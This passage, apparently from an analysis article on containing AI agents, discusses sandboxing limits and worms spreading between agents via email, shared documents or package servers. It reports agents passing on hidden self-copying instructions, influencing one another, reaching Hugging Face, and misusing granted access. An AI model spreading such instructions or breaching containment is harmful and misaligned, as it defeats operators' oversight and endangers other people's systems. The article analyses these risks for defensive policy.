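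The improvement also came from instructions and software around the model, which an operator can remove. OpenAI had left them out of the July tests. The tests where agents have caused the most trouble would therefore be the least likely to include production instructions.

Everyday agents are harder to isolate because people want them to communicate. In an essay on sandboxing, Green explains how this could allow a worm to spread. OpenAI's agents had influenced one another through messages on a shared package server, and Green points out that email and shared documents could play the same role for personal agents. Green also cites evidence from OpenAI that models will pass on hidden instructions that copy themselves, though no such attack has appeared outside research. A strong sandbox around each agent would not stop such a worm if all the agents could send and read email.

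Better isolation would probably be enough for tests that can run without the internet, if operators maintain it, but not for agents that have to act on other people's systems, where the operator must rely partly on the model's judgement. Isolation can still limit the damage when that judgement fails. AISI, whose own agents misused access they were meant to have, still concludes that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

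Schneier rejects all three positions. He calls attempts at control futile and argues that policy should turn to defence. His argument is persuasive for models that criminals or hostile governments run, because no AI company's sandbox can restrain those models, but less so for a company's own agents. Removing one connection would probably have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face.
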